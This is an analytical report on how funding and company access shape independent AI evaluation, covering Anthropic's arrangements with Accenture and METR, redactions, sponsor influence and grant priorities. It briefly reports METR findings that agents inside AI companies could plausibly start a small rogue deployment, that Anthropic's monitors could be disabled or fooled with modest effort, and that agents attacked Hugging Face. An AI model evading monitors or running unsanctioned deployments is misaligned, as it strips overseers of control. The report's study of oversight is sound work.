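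Anthropic has acknowledged that paying its own evaluator is a problem. According to Stanciuc, the company would prefer pooled or government funding but says it will pay directly because neither exists yet for this work. It also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators can see or how they should report it.

Paying Accenture now is defensible if the alternative is no embedded evaluators for a year or more. But a temporary arrangement could easily become permanent once both companies have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Anthropic could reduce that risk by committing to transfer its payments to an independent body when one is ready, and by publishing Accenture's rights to report its findings in the meantime.

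### METR's unpaid team at Anthropic

Anthropic has a different arrangement with METR, which does not accept money from AI companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees work at Anthropic's offices. Anthropic provides equipment and a workspace as in-kind support, and METR pays its staff from its own funds.

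METR can afford this because its donors now give much more. METR's *Updates* page reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, for work that includes risk assessments, incident investigations and tests of monitoring systems. METR and Redwood Research each supplied an employee to attack OpenAI's internal monitoring system for three weeks, and reported several new vulnerabilities in October.

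Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings under the new arrangement. It can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can disclose that Anthropic has had information removed and whether its findings depend on that information.

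These terms were seriously tested soon afterwards, when METR assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it, so readers had to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

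On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with its host that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it could have vetoed it. It removed a great deal from the November assessment, over which it had less formal power, probably because the November team had extensive nonpublic data, while the October review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. An evaluator with more access has more confidential information to protect, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of its independence. Readers need to know whether the conclusions depend on the redacted evidence and who decided to redact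 it.

| Agreement | Who pays for the evaluator's work | The company's power over what the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI and OpenAI, FrontierMath | OpenAI | Permission needed to name OpenAI or share its problems; Epoch free to publish scores |
| METR's October 2026 review for Anthropic | METR | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's November 2026 assessment at Anthropic | METR | Could redact nonpublic information; METR could disclose this |
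| Accenture's embedded work at Anthropic | Anthropic, alongside Accenture's own investment | No common standard for reporting |

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. SecureBio has received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic helped finance. A lab can therefore have a financial connection to a developer it evaluates even if the developer has never paid it directly.

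In its October update, Anthropic said independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the financial part of this test. Operational independence is harder for any embedded team, because the company controls the building, the computers and the data. Whether Accenture meets the test depends on how much income counts as dependence, and on whether the test applies to the whole firm or only the unit doing the work.

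According to EconoTimes, Anthropic hopes by 15 December 2026 to propose ways for governments to fund and otherwise support embedded evaluators. It has compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison is useful, but it makes the current arrangement look better than it is, because bank examiners have legal powers and banks cannot send them away.

### What this means for small labs

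Anthropic's expected investment averages at least $200 million a year, about 40 times what METR said each of its main lines of work could use in 2026. Half the annual sum would pay for 400 researchers at $250,000 each, compared with the 27 technical staff METR lists.

There are not 400 experienced evaluators looking for work. Accenture can train some of its existing employees, but it will probably also want people who have already designed tests of dangerous abilities, many of whom work at small labs. A lab with eight researchers that loses two to better-paid jobs may have to abandon a project, even if its own funding is unchanged. METR's growing budget could also make it harder for smaller nonprofits to hire and keep staff, because they compete with it for the same people.

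Small labs could also gain work. Accenture knows a lot about how large companies use software, but that knowledge is of limited use in judging whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus. Accenture may find it quicker to hire a specialist lab for that part of an evaluation than to build a team. Anthropic's work with SecureBio suggests that developers will also keep going directly to specialists.

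A lab that subcontracts for Accenture would have to consider Accenture's contract with Anthropic as well as its own. The lab's contract might let it publish its results while Accenture's contract with Anthropic treats all findings as confidential. Accenture would then have promised the lab a right it could not grant. Before starting, the lab should ask to see the relevant clauses of Accenture's contract with Anthropic or get Anthropic's written consent to publish.

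Large clients often prefer a supplier that can cover many subjects, meet strict security requirements and accept legal liability. A five-person lab may be better at testing models and still fail to qualify. It could join with other labs to share security and legal staff, or sell itself to a larger company, as Faculty did when it agreed in January 2026 to become part of Accenture. Faculty's staff gained the resources of a much larger firm, along with that firm's business ties to the developers whose models they test.

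## How funding can influence findings

A developer that supports an evaluation could affect its result by choosing a friendly evaluator, limiting what the evaluator examines, influencing its judgement calls, delaying or softening the report, or leaving the evaluator afraid of losing future money or access. Any of these can happen without a falsified score or a cash payment.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or only agrees to one.

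### Five routes of influence

#### Choosing a friendly evaluator

A developer can get a milder report by choosing assessors who are already inclined to write one. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI alone chose them, though it seems to have chosen well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them credible choices but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

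Many evaluators also have personal links to the industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Guidelight, whose chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A link like this is not evidence that an evaluator's reports are lenient. Someone who used to work at a developer may know its weaknesses, and may have left because of them.

To detect biased selection, a researcher would need to know which labs the developer turned down. If the chosen labs regularly reported lower risks than rejected labs that tested the same models, that would be a reason to suspect bias.

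#### Limiting the scope

An evaluator can answer its question accurately and still miss the main problem. Anthropic gave METR (2026) API access for ten business days for a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

That is a reasonable way to use ten days, but it depends on the company's honesty. METR had acknowledged in October 2025, when it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

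The best evidence that an evaluation's scope was restricted is a comparison between what the evaluator asked for and what it got. Readers can make this comparison for METR's investigation at OpenAI because METR published its own list of questions for such investigations on 28 July, the day before OpenAI agreed to let the team in.

#### Influencing judgement calls

Evaluators make many decisions that have no single right answer, such as what counts as cheating by an agent, how much computing to allow it and which older models to compare it with. These decisions can change the results considerably. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for example, the main analysis estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate on a combined index of benchmarks. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed gave estimates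 from 1.1 to 2.9 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. An evaluator could therefore have reported a small change or a near-tripling without making an error.

The result a developer would prefer isn't always obvious. A high score in mathematics helps to sell a model, but a high score on a test of whether the model can help with biological weapons may oblige the developer to add expensive safeguards. Signs of faster progress may please investors but worry regulators. Anyone checking for bias should therefore decide which result would favour the company before seeing the results.

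This kind of bias would appear as a pattern across many reports, with close judgments tending to favor the company. A second analyst could also check for it by reanalyzing the data without knowing which developer it came from. With a single report, readers can at least check whether the evaluator disclosed how the result changes under other assumptions, as METR did.

#### Delaying or softening publication

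METR (2026) recorded its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November. The delay probably reflects the timing of the release, because the text comes from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model and its tests. But the findings were out of date by publication, as METR had since learned much more from its work inside Anthropic. It referred readers to the assessment it had published four days earlier.

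METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final wording. Readers who see only the final wording cannot tell whether an edit corrected a mistake or weakened a criticism. Company comments sometimes improve a report. Some of the changes that Jurkovic and colleagues made to their October review after Anthropic commented on it improved the methodology.

Dated drafts would show what changed between versions. METR (2026) came close to providing them in May by publishing both the original and an updated version of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, with an appendix explaining the changes.

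#### Fear of losing money or access

An evaluator's fear is the hardest influence to detect, because the developer doesn't need to do or say anything. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who worries that he will lose a job offer and future invitations if his report is anything less than glowing. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, cannot address how the prospect of future access affects current work. The forum is a group of twelve organisations that includes METR.

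Even a small risk of losing funding may be enough to change how a lab words a finding. Suppose a lab receives $600,000 a year in free credits and thinks that publishing one blunt paragraph has a 5% chance of ending them. The paragraph then has an expected cost of $30,000 a year, and the lab could easily persuade itself that softening the wording wouldn't change the meaning.

Researchers could look for this effect by tracking whether developers invite labs back after critical reports, and on what terms. They could also survey former staff anonymously and compare a lab's reports from before and after it found other funding. If the later reports were noticeably blunter, that would be strong evidence that fear had softened the earlier ones.

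### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medicine has much more data on funding and results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews 75 papers that compared studies of drugs or medical devices by sponsor. The review was done for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.37. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The ratio for favourable overall conclusions was slightly higher, at 1.34. On harmful side effects, the reviewers could combine only four papers, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to support a conclusion either way.

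Poor technique does not seem to explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on randomisation and follow-up, and they were more likely to have adequate blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who is getting the treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias comes from how the results are written up.

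Funding may also influence findings through the choice of question. A drug company can favor its new drug in a well-run trial by comparing it with too low a dose of an old one. An AI developer could similarly give its own model a larger token budget than a competitor's, or pay for tests of a skill it already knows the model has. A company can also leave a disappointing study unpublished.

Companies choose which trials to fund and may prefer those of products that are likely to work, so the ratio does not measure influence alone. The consistent association that Lundh and colleagues found is a good reason for suspicion, but it can't show what any one sponsor did.

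#### How well the comparison fits

Drug companies often design and run the trials they sponsor, so the closest parallel in AI is a developer's report on its own model. An outside lab that uses free credits has considerably more freedom. AI evaluations are also much easier to repeat than drug trials. Another lab can retest a public model within weeks, as Epoch AI did with o3 on FrontierMath.

Medicine has public registers where researchers record a trial's plan before they start, which lets reviewers spot a study that was never published or a measure that changed along the way. AI evaluations have no equivalent, so outsiders cannot count the tests that a developer paid for but did not publish.

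A similar comparison for AI would need a lot of evaluations. Suppose that half of independently funded evaluations favour the developer, and that the true ratio is the same as in medicine, so that 63.5% of company-supported evaluations do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, a researcher would need this many evaluations in each group:

**(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.635 × 0.365) ÷ (0.635 − 0.5)² ≈ 207**

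An unpaired study of company-supported and independently funded labs would need more than 400 comparable evaluations in total. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. A more practical design would pair the results by having a company-supported lab and an independently funded one test the same version of the same model on the same tasks. Differences between models would then cancel out, and the study would need fewer evaluations.

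### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence of cause and effect. Certain industrial plants there had to have a private firm audit their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the effects of changing this arrangement.

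Researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to divide 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the usual system. In the other, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was about 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Plants audited under the new system then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

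Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so the researchers could be confident that it caused the improvement. They could not tell which part of it mattered most, because they had changed the selection, payment and checking together. A scheme that copied only the central pool might achieve much less.

In both the old Gujarat system and a commercial AI evaluation, the company being examined chooses and pays the examiner, as Anthropic does with Accenture.

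AI evaluation is less like Gujarat's pollution audits in other ways. The auditors measured known pollutants against a legal limit, so another team with the right instrument could prove them wrong. AI evaluators often have no agreed limit and no settled way to measure the risk. Plant owners also had little use for an honest audit, whereas an AI developer may want to find a dangerous flaw before its customers or an attacker does.

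New laws could put AI evaluation labs in the position Gujarat's auditors were in. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large developers of frontier models to undergo annual third-party audits from 2028. If developers can choose and pay their auditors, a strict firm could lose a regular fee to a more lenient competitor. Regulators could copy the repeat measurements used in Gujarat by having a second lab redo a random sample of the tests, provided that the developer had to give that lab the same access.

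### METR's record with the companies it tests

METR publishes the terms of many of its agreements with developers, so much of the direct evidence from AI comes from its work.

Companies could withdraw silently from METR's Frontier Risk Report, which presumably made them easier to recruit but could have hidden the worst results. Suppose an evaluator starts work at ten companies and finds serious faults at three. If two of those three withdraw, the published report will cover eight companies, only one with serious faults. The apparent rate will be 12.5% instead of 30%, even if everything in the report is true.

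Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI completed the process, but because companies could leave silently, readers can't tell whether any others started it. METR could have reduced this problem by announcing the participants at the beginning, though some companies might then have refused to join.

The four companies stayed despite some unwelcome findings. In its summary, METR says that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic needed only modest effort to disable or fool the company's existing monitors. More reassuringly, METR also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation.

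#### Disagreements with Anthropic

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR later updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match.

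The disagreement in November concerned Anthropic's August report, in which the company told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet ...". Brinsa reports that a private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote, in a qualification left out of the public version, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

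METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with that indicator, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR judged that the August report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic had softened its own findings, and METR could point this out because it had access to the private version.

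In the separate assessment it published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The team was not unanimous, and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 times or 3 times. When METR included models from all developers in its benchmark analysis, it got 1.4 times. It suggested that the difference may be because the analysis understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because Anthropic's models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

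Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR accepted no payment for this work but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. METR still published criticism of Anthropic, which is good evidence that free tokens do not make METR agree with the company, but weaker evidence about other evaluation labs. METR's donors could probably have paid for the tokens if Anthropic had withdrawn them. A startup that earned a third of its income from Anthropic would have taken a much bigger risk by publishing the same criticism.

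METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" because of Anthropic's redactions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help competitors.

That reason is plausible, and METR recorded it without endorsing it, but outsiders can't test it. Evidence that would help a competitor could also embarrass Anthropic, and redacting it for the first reason would hide the embarrassing information too.

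### The case for company support

Evaluators could not run many of the most useful tests without help from developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent it runs. An outsider with an ordinary API key cannot examine those procedures. Apollo has an interest in the argument, since it is one of the labs OpenAI has chosen, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

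Developers also hold information that they cannot reasonably publish. Anthropic says that some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the information to evaluators, who can publish their conclusions. The November review supports this defence, because if METR had refused all help from Anthropic, it would not have seen the private estimate, and nobody outside the company would have known that the public version left something out.

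Reputation should discourage evaluators from abusing this trust. A developer gains little from a report that nobody believes, and a lab caught doing one client a favour may lose the others. Over several years, an honest lab should therefore do better than a compliant one.

METR's recent history fits that argument. It criticised Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, and by October Anthropic had given a METR team access similar to an employee's. On 22 October, METR published the weaknesses it had helped to find in OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI signed its agreement with METR 25 days later. Negotiations may have started before METR published, but OpenAI could have called them off.

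However, these cases come from the labs that developers kept inviting. A lab that lost its access after a harsh report might say nothing in the hope of getting it back, or be too small for anyone to notice. METR is also unusually well known, and a company that excluded it would attract criticism.

Reputation protects accuracy only when others can discover the errors. In Gujarat, plants hired their own auditors and hardly anyone repeated the measurements, so an auditor probably got more work by being known as lenient than as accurate. An evaluation lab that inflates a public model's score on a public benchmark risks exposure because others can repeat the test, but one that misreads confidential evidence is much less likely to be caught. Reputation therefore protects accuracy least in evaluations done inside AI companies, which depend most on the companies' cooperation.

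The need for access does not justify every condition attached to it. A company can supply credits and confidential data without gaining the right to edit the report. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings. METR's unpaid agreements meet the payment condition. Anthropic's opportunity to edit the Mythos summaries is harder to reconcile with full editorial control, even though METR had to approve the result.

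The letter also asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ. This would be especially useful for evidence the public cannot see. If two labs with different funders read the same redacted material and reached different conclusions, readers would at least learn that the evidence was ambiguous. If the labs agreed, readers would have a better reason to trust the conclusion than one lab's reputation.

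## How funding shapes which evaluations get done

Funders can influence which tests a lab runs, often without meaning to. Because a lab can only report on tests that somebody paid for, it can give the public a skewed view of AI even if it reports every result accurately.

### Calls, credits and customers

Funders steer research most openly through calls for proposals. In November 2024, the AI Safety Fund listed six subjects in its biosecurity call, including whether a model could help someone hide the making of a biological weapon or get past the security around a dangerous virus. It listed four more in its cybersecurity call, such as forecasting how AI will affect the number of attacks. Both calls limited projects to a year and to frontier AI, though the biosecurity call also allowed specialised tools for biological design. A researcher planning a three-year study of whom a hiring tool rejects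 would have had no reason to apply.

These subjects matched the companies' own concerns. The Frontier Model Forum had already set up working groups on biology and cybersecurity. Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund* reported in 2023 that the founding companies wanted to evaluate "potentially dangerous capabilities of frontier systems". The companies had good reasons to worry about those capabilities, but researchers with other concerns had to look elsewhere for funding.

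API credits influence which models a lab evaluates by making the donor's models cheaper to test. Suppose a lab has $10,000 in credits from one developer and $1,000 in cash, and each attempt at a task costs $12.50. It can run 800 attempts on that developer's models and 80 on other developers' models. A lab with credits can still test competitors' models. Adan and colleagues describe Uhura, a benchmark by the African research community Masakhane, which had free credits from OpenAI but also tested Anthropic's models.

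Labs can also get computing more easily than money for salaries, since cloud credits cannot pay staff. This favours tests that software can run and score by itself. A study of how patients act on a chatbot's medical advice may need hardly any computing, but it needs staff to recruit the patients, interview them and check what happened.

Developers who pay for tests usually want something they can use in a product or a safety report. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an employee of a for-profit developer says evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A company that has promised to add safeguards once its models can help with biological weapons needs a test for that ability, so a lab that builds one will probably find a customer more easily than a lab that wants to measure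 a model's carbon emissions.

An early choice of what to evaluate can also reinforce itself. Dave and colleagues built a simulation with six developers, 51 groups of consumers and four types of funder. In the simulation, money flows towards developers with high benchmark scores, which gives developers more reason to improve on whatever the benchmarks already measure. The simulated benchmarks give reasoning and coding more weight than those skills have in consumers' needs. The researchers set those weights themselves, drawing on the benchmarks of 2023, so the simulation suggests how a mismatch could persist but doesn't measure the size of the real one.

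### What the AI Safety Fund paid for

The Frontier Model Forum has published the titles of the 11 projects in the AI Safety Fund's second round. Four are mainly about biology, three about cybersecurity and three about AI agents. The other, by FAR.AI, compares the strength of models' safety measures with that of their attackers.

Two of the biology projects are borderline. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, so its project could equally count as agent research. FutureHouse is building benchmarks for AI that designs experiments, and the project's title does not mention biology. Reclassifying both would leave two projects on biology, three on cybersecurity, four on agents and two on other subjects.

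Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes two earlier biology projects that the fund supported. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with photographs or microscope images. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

At about the same time, the UK government opened its own programme and set aside £4 million for the first phase, similar to the AI Safety Fund's second round (*Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*). The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists the winners, with grants of up to £200,000 each.

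| Main subject | AI Safety Fund, second round | AI Safety Fund, two earlier projects | UK Systemic Safety Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| AI agents | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 11 | 2 | 20 |

Of the 15 British projects under "other", five each concern a particular field: finance, health care, the courts, hazardous industry and self-driving vehicles. Three are about workers and public services, two about misinformation and two about privacy. The last three cover broader questions, such as how to investigate AI incidents. Two of the 15 also involve agents. Not all of the 20 projects are evaluations.

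Biology, cybersecurity and agents account for ten of the 11 projects in the AI Safety Fund's second round, but only five of the 20 British projects. Judging by their titles, none of the fund's 13 known projects is mainly about bias, privacy, working conditions or the environment. The fund had also asked for research on synthetic media, such as deepfakes, but none of the 11 winning titles is clearly about that, perhaps because nobody sent a good enough proposal.

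Most of the difference between the two programmes probably comes from their calls for proposals. The British call was about protecting society's systems from AI, so it attracted people who study hospitals and workplaces. Governments don't always prefer such subjects. The same institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on controlling AI systems and has £27 million, more than three times the £8.5 million planned for the whole systemic safety programme.

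### Social impact

Reuel and colleagues looked at seven subjects that evaluators could study before anyone puts a model to a particular use:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

Researchers collected 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 (no evaluation of a subject) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test and its result). They also interviewed ten people at for-profit and nonprofit developers.

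Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and outside evaluations 2.64. The way the researchers found their sources probably exaggerates the gap. They searched for outside studies of each subject and kept the peer-reviewed ones, which would tend to describe their tests in detail, while a developer's report could score zero for anything it left out. The scores also measure how fully a test was described, not how good it was. Some of the researchers disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

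Average scores for environmental reporting fell from 2.0 for models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. Developers evidently knew how to report these costs and later mostly stopped. One interviewee said the environment had become a "touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad. Another said their company downplayed bias because of the political climate. Reporting on bias also declined overall, although it picked up in the last quarter studied.

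Outside labs can test a public model for bias with an API key, but they need the developer to tell them how much electricity the model used or how much its data labellers were paid. Only about 8% of developers' reports covered labour at all, and hardly any outside work did either. More money for labs would not fix this unless developers also disclosed the facts.

Some subjects also get attention because people know how to measure them. Sensitive content was the most consistently covered of the seven. Interviewees said companies worry that toxic output could damage their reputations, and one explained that sensitive content was also easier to define and measure than the other subjects. A lab with a one-year grant has a similar reason to prefer a subject with established tests, even if its funder has no preference.

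### Poorer countries

Outside evaluators in Reuel and colleagues' sample focused most on American models, followed by Chinese ones, probably because those are the most popular. Models with fewer users got much less scrutiny, which may be reasonable for any one lab but leaves people who rely on those models with little independent information.

Adan and colleagues distinguish control over an evaluation's design, including its tasks and scoring, from control over the resources it needs, such as computing, money and access to models. They began with more than 200 sources on AI evaluation in Africa, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers classified every project separately and then settled their disagreements.

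In four of the projects, outsiders controlled the resources and most or all of the design, while Africans contributed data, language skills or some of the tasks. In five, Africans led the design but relied on other people's resources or ran no models. Africans controlled both the design and at least some of the resources in only three.

A Barcelona team's study of AI and fetal ultrasound used scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer-grade graphics processor. Cloud credits would not have enabled the hospitals to run the evaluation themselves, because they lacked the specialist staff, institutional support and authority to do so.

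The researchers also examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which is an official language of Kenya. Kenya could therefore add tasks on the dangers it cared about, but had little control over the scoring tool used to determine whether a model had passed.

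Canada is much richer, but there is no record of it running models in any of the three tests either. So national income is only part of the explanation, and both countries may have chosen their roles. The researchers can't tell from public documents whether they did, so they plan to interview the participants.

### How a budget limits the design

A budget also limits how precisely a lab can answer the question it has chosen. If the tasks are independent and an agent either passes or fails each one, the standard error of its score is:

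**standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

Here *p* is the share of tasks the agent passes and *n* is the number of tasks. Halving the standard error requires four times as many tasks. For an agent that passes half of its tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and 2.5 with 400.

At $12.50 an attempt, with one attempt per task, the cost of running the model would rise from $1,250 for 100 tasks to $5,000 for 400. Halving the error again, to 1.25 points, would take 1,600 tasks and cost $20,000. Some labs could still afford that, but it covers only one model and doesn't include the cost of writing the tasks.

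Comparing two scores is harder, as with FrontierMath's holdout set. If two models each attempt a separate set of 100 tasks and pass about half, the difference between their scores has to be at least about 14 points to be statistically significant. Giving both models the same tasks usually helps, since neither can get an easier set by luck.

The formula understates the standard error when tasks resemble one another. Suppose a lab writes five questions about each of 20 documents. If a model gets either all five questions about a document right or all five wrong, the lab has only 20 independent results. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is then about 11 points instead of the 5 the formula gives.

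#### Credits buy repeats more easily than new tasks

Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for writing new ones. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each task in one half of a benchmark and a 10% chance in the other half. Its average is 50%. With *k* attempts at each task, the standard error has two parts:

**√((0.16 ÷ n) + (0.09 ÷ (n × k)))**

Part of the error in a benchmark score comes from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark, and the rest comes from the agent's luck on each attempt. More attempts at each task reduce only the second part. Six attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error of 4.2 points, while one attempt at each of 600 tasks gives 2.0. Both designs take 600 attempts and use the same number of tokens.

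However, the 600-task benchmark needs 500 more tasks, which adds $250,000 in cash if experts charge $500 to write and check each one. Going from one attempt to six on the original 100 tasks costs only $6,250 in tokens, which API credits can cover. A lab with plenty of credits and little cash will tend to repeat a small benchmark, even when it would learn more from a larger one.

### What a lab gives up first

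If a lab wanted to test six models on 150 tasks, with six attempts at each, it would need $67,500 at $12.50 an attempt. With only $12,000, it could test one model as planned or all six with one attempt per task. Either would cost $11,250.

Testing all six would produce a more interesting leaderboard, which a lab that needs donors' attention may prefer, but it would not show whether an agent that passed a task could do it again. That matters a lot for dangerous abilities, because an attacker may need only one success, and for everyday tasks that a customer may need the agent to complete every time.

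If credits cover only some of the models, the lab will probably drop the most expensive ones that aren't covered. CFAgentBench's public leaderboard reflects a similar choice. It provides a good deal of information about cheap models but doesn't show how the best ones compare.

A lab with generous credits but little cash is more likely to give up the human comparison. Without one, it may know that a model answers 60% of questions about a dangerous procedure correctly, but not whether the model helps people more than an internet search does. The comparison is expensive because people's results vary, so it needs many participants. With 50 people in each group and about half of them succeeding, the difference between the groups' success rates has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the study could miss a fairly large effect. Reducing that to 5 points takes 200 people in each group. At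 an assumed $1,000 a person, the cost rises from $100,000 to $400,000, two thirds of the AI Safety Fund's largest grant.

Companies can fund this kind of work when they want the answer. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, jointly funded a large study of whether AI helps beginners carry out a multi-step biology procedure in a real laboratory. One group could use a leading model and the other only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts was to review the results and decide when to release them.

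Replication is probably the easiest work for a lab to give up. Not repeating another lab's evaluation leaves no gap in a lab's own report, and neither of the AI Safety Fund's November 2024 calls listed replication among its subjects. The fund did ask applicants to explain how other scientists would check their findings, but a plan for checking doesn't pay anyone to carry it out.

### Catastrophic risks and present harms

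Some people think tests for catastrophic risks take money and attention from harms AI is already causing. Others think even catastrophic risks get far too little testing.

Branch (2025) provides much of the factual basis for the first view. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives for the consumer group Public Citizen, Branch argued that AI's harms are "no longer speculative", citing election deepfakes, sexual images of children, discrimination, workplace surveillance and fraud. The testimony was about regulation, not evaluation budgets. But if these harms are already widespread, it is hard to justify a large AI testing fund with no known project mainly about any of them.

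It makes sense to test for catastrophes in advance, because nobody can wait for an AI-assisted pandemic to find out whether a model makes one easier to start. Present harms are usually said to leave evidence, since victims complain, journalists investigate and courts hear cases. But these harms are harder to detect than that suggests, because someone rejected by a biased hiring tool, for example, may never know it was involved.

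The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned in September 2026 that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential risks or neglect the harms that affect people most. Its example was a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, so paying for tests of a present harm isn't enough if the tests cover too little.

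Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the funding of independent assessors "brittle and unsustainable". This supports the case for more money in general, including for labs that study bias.

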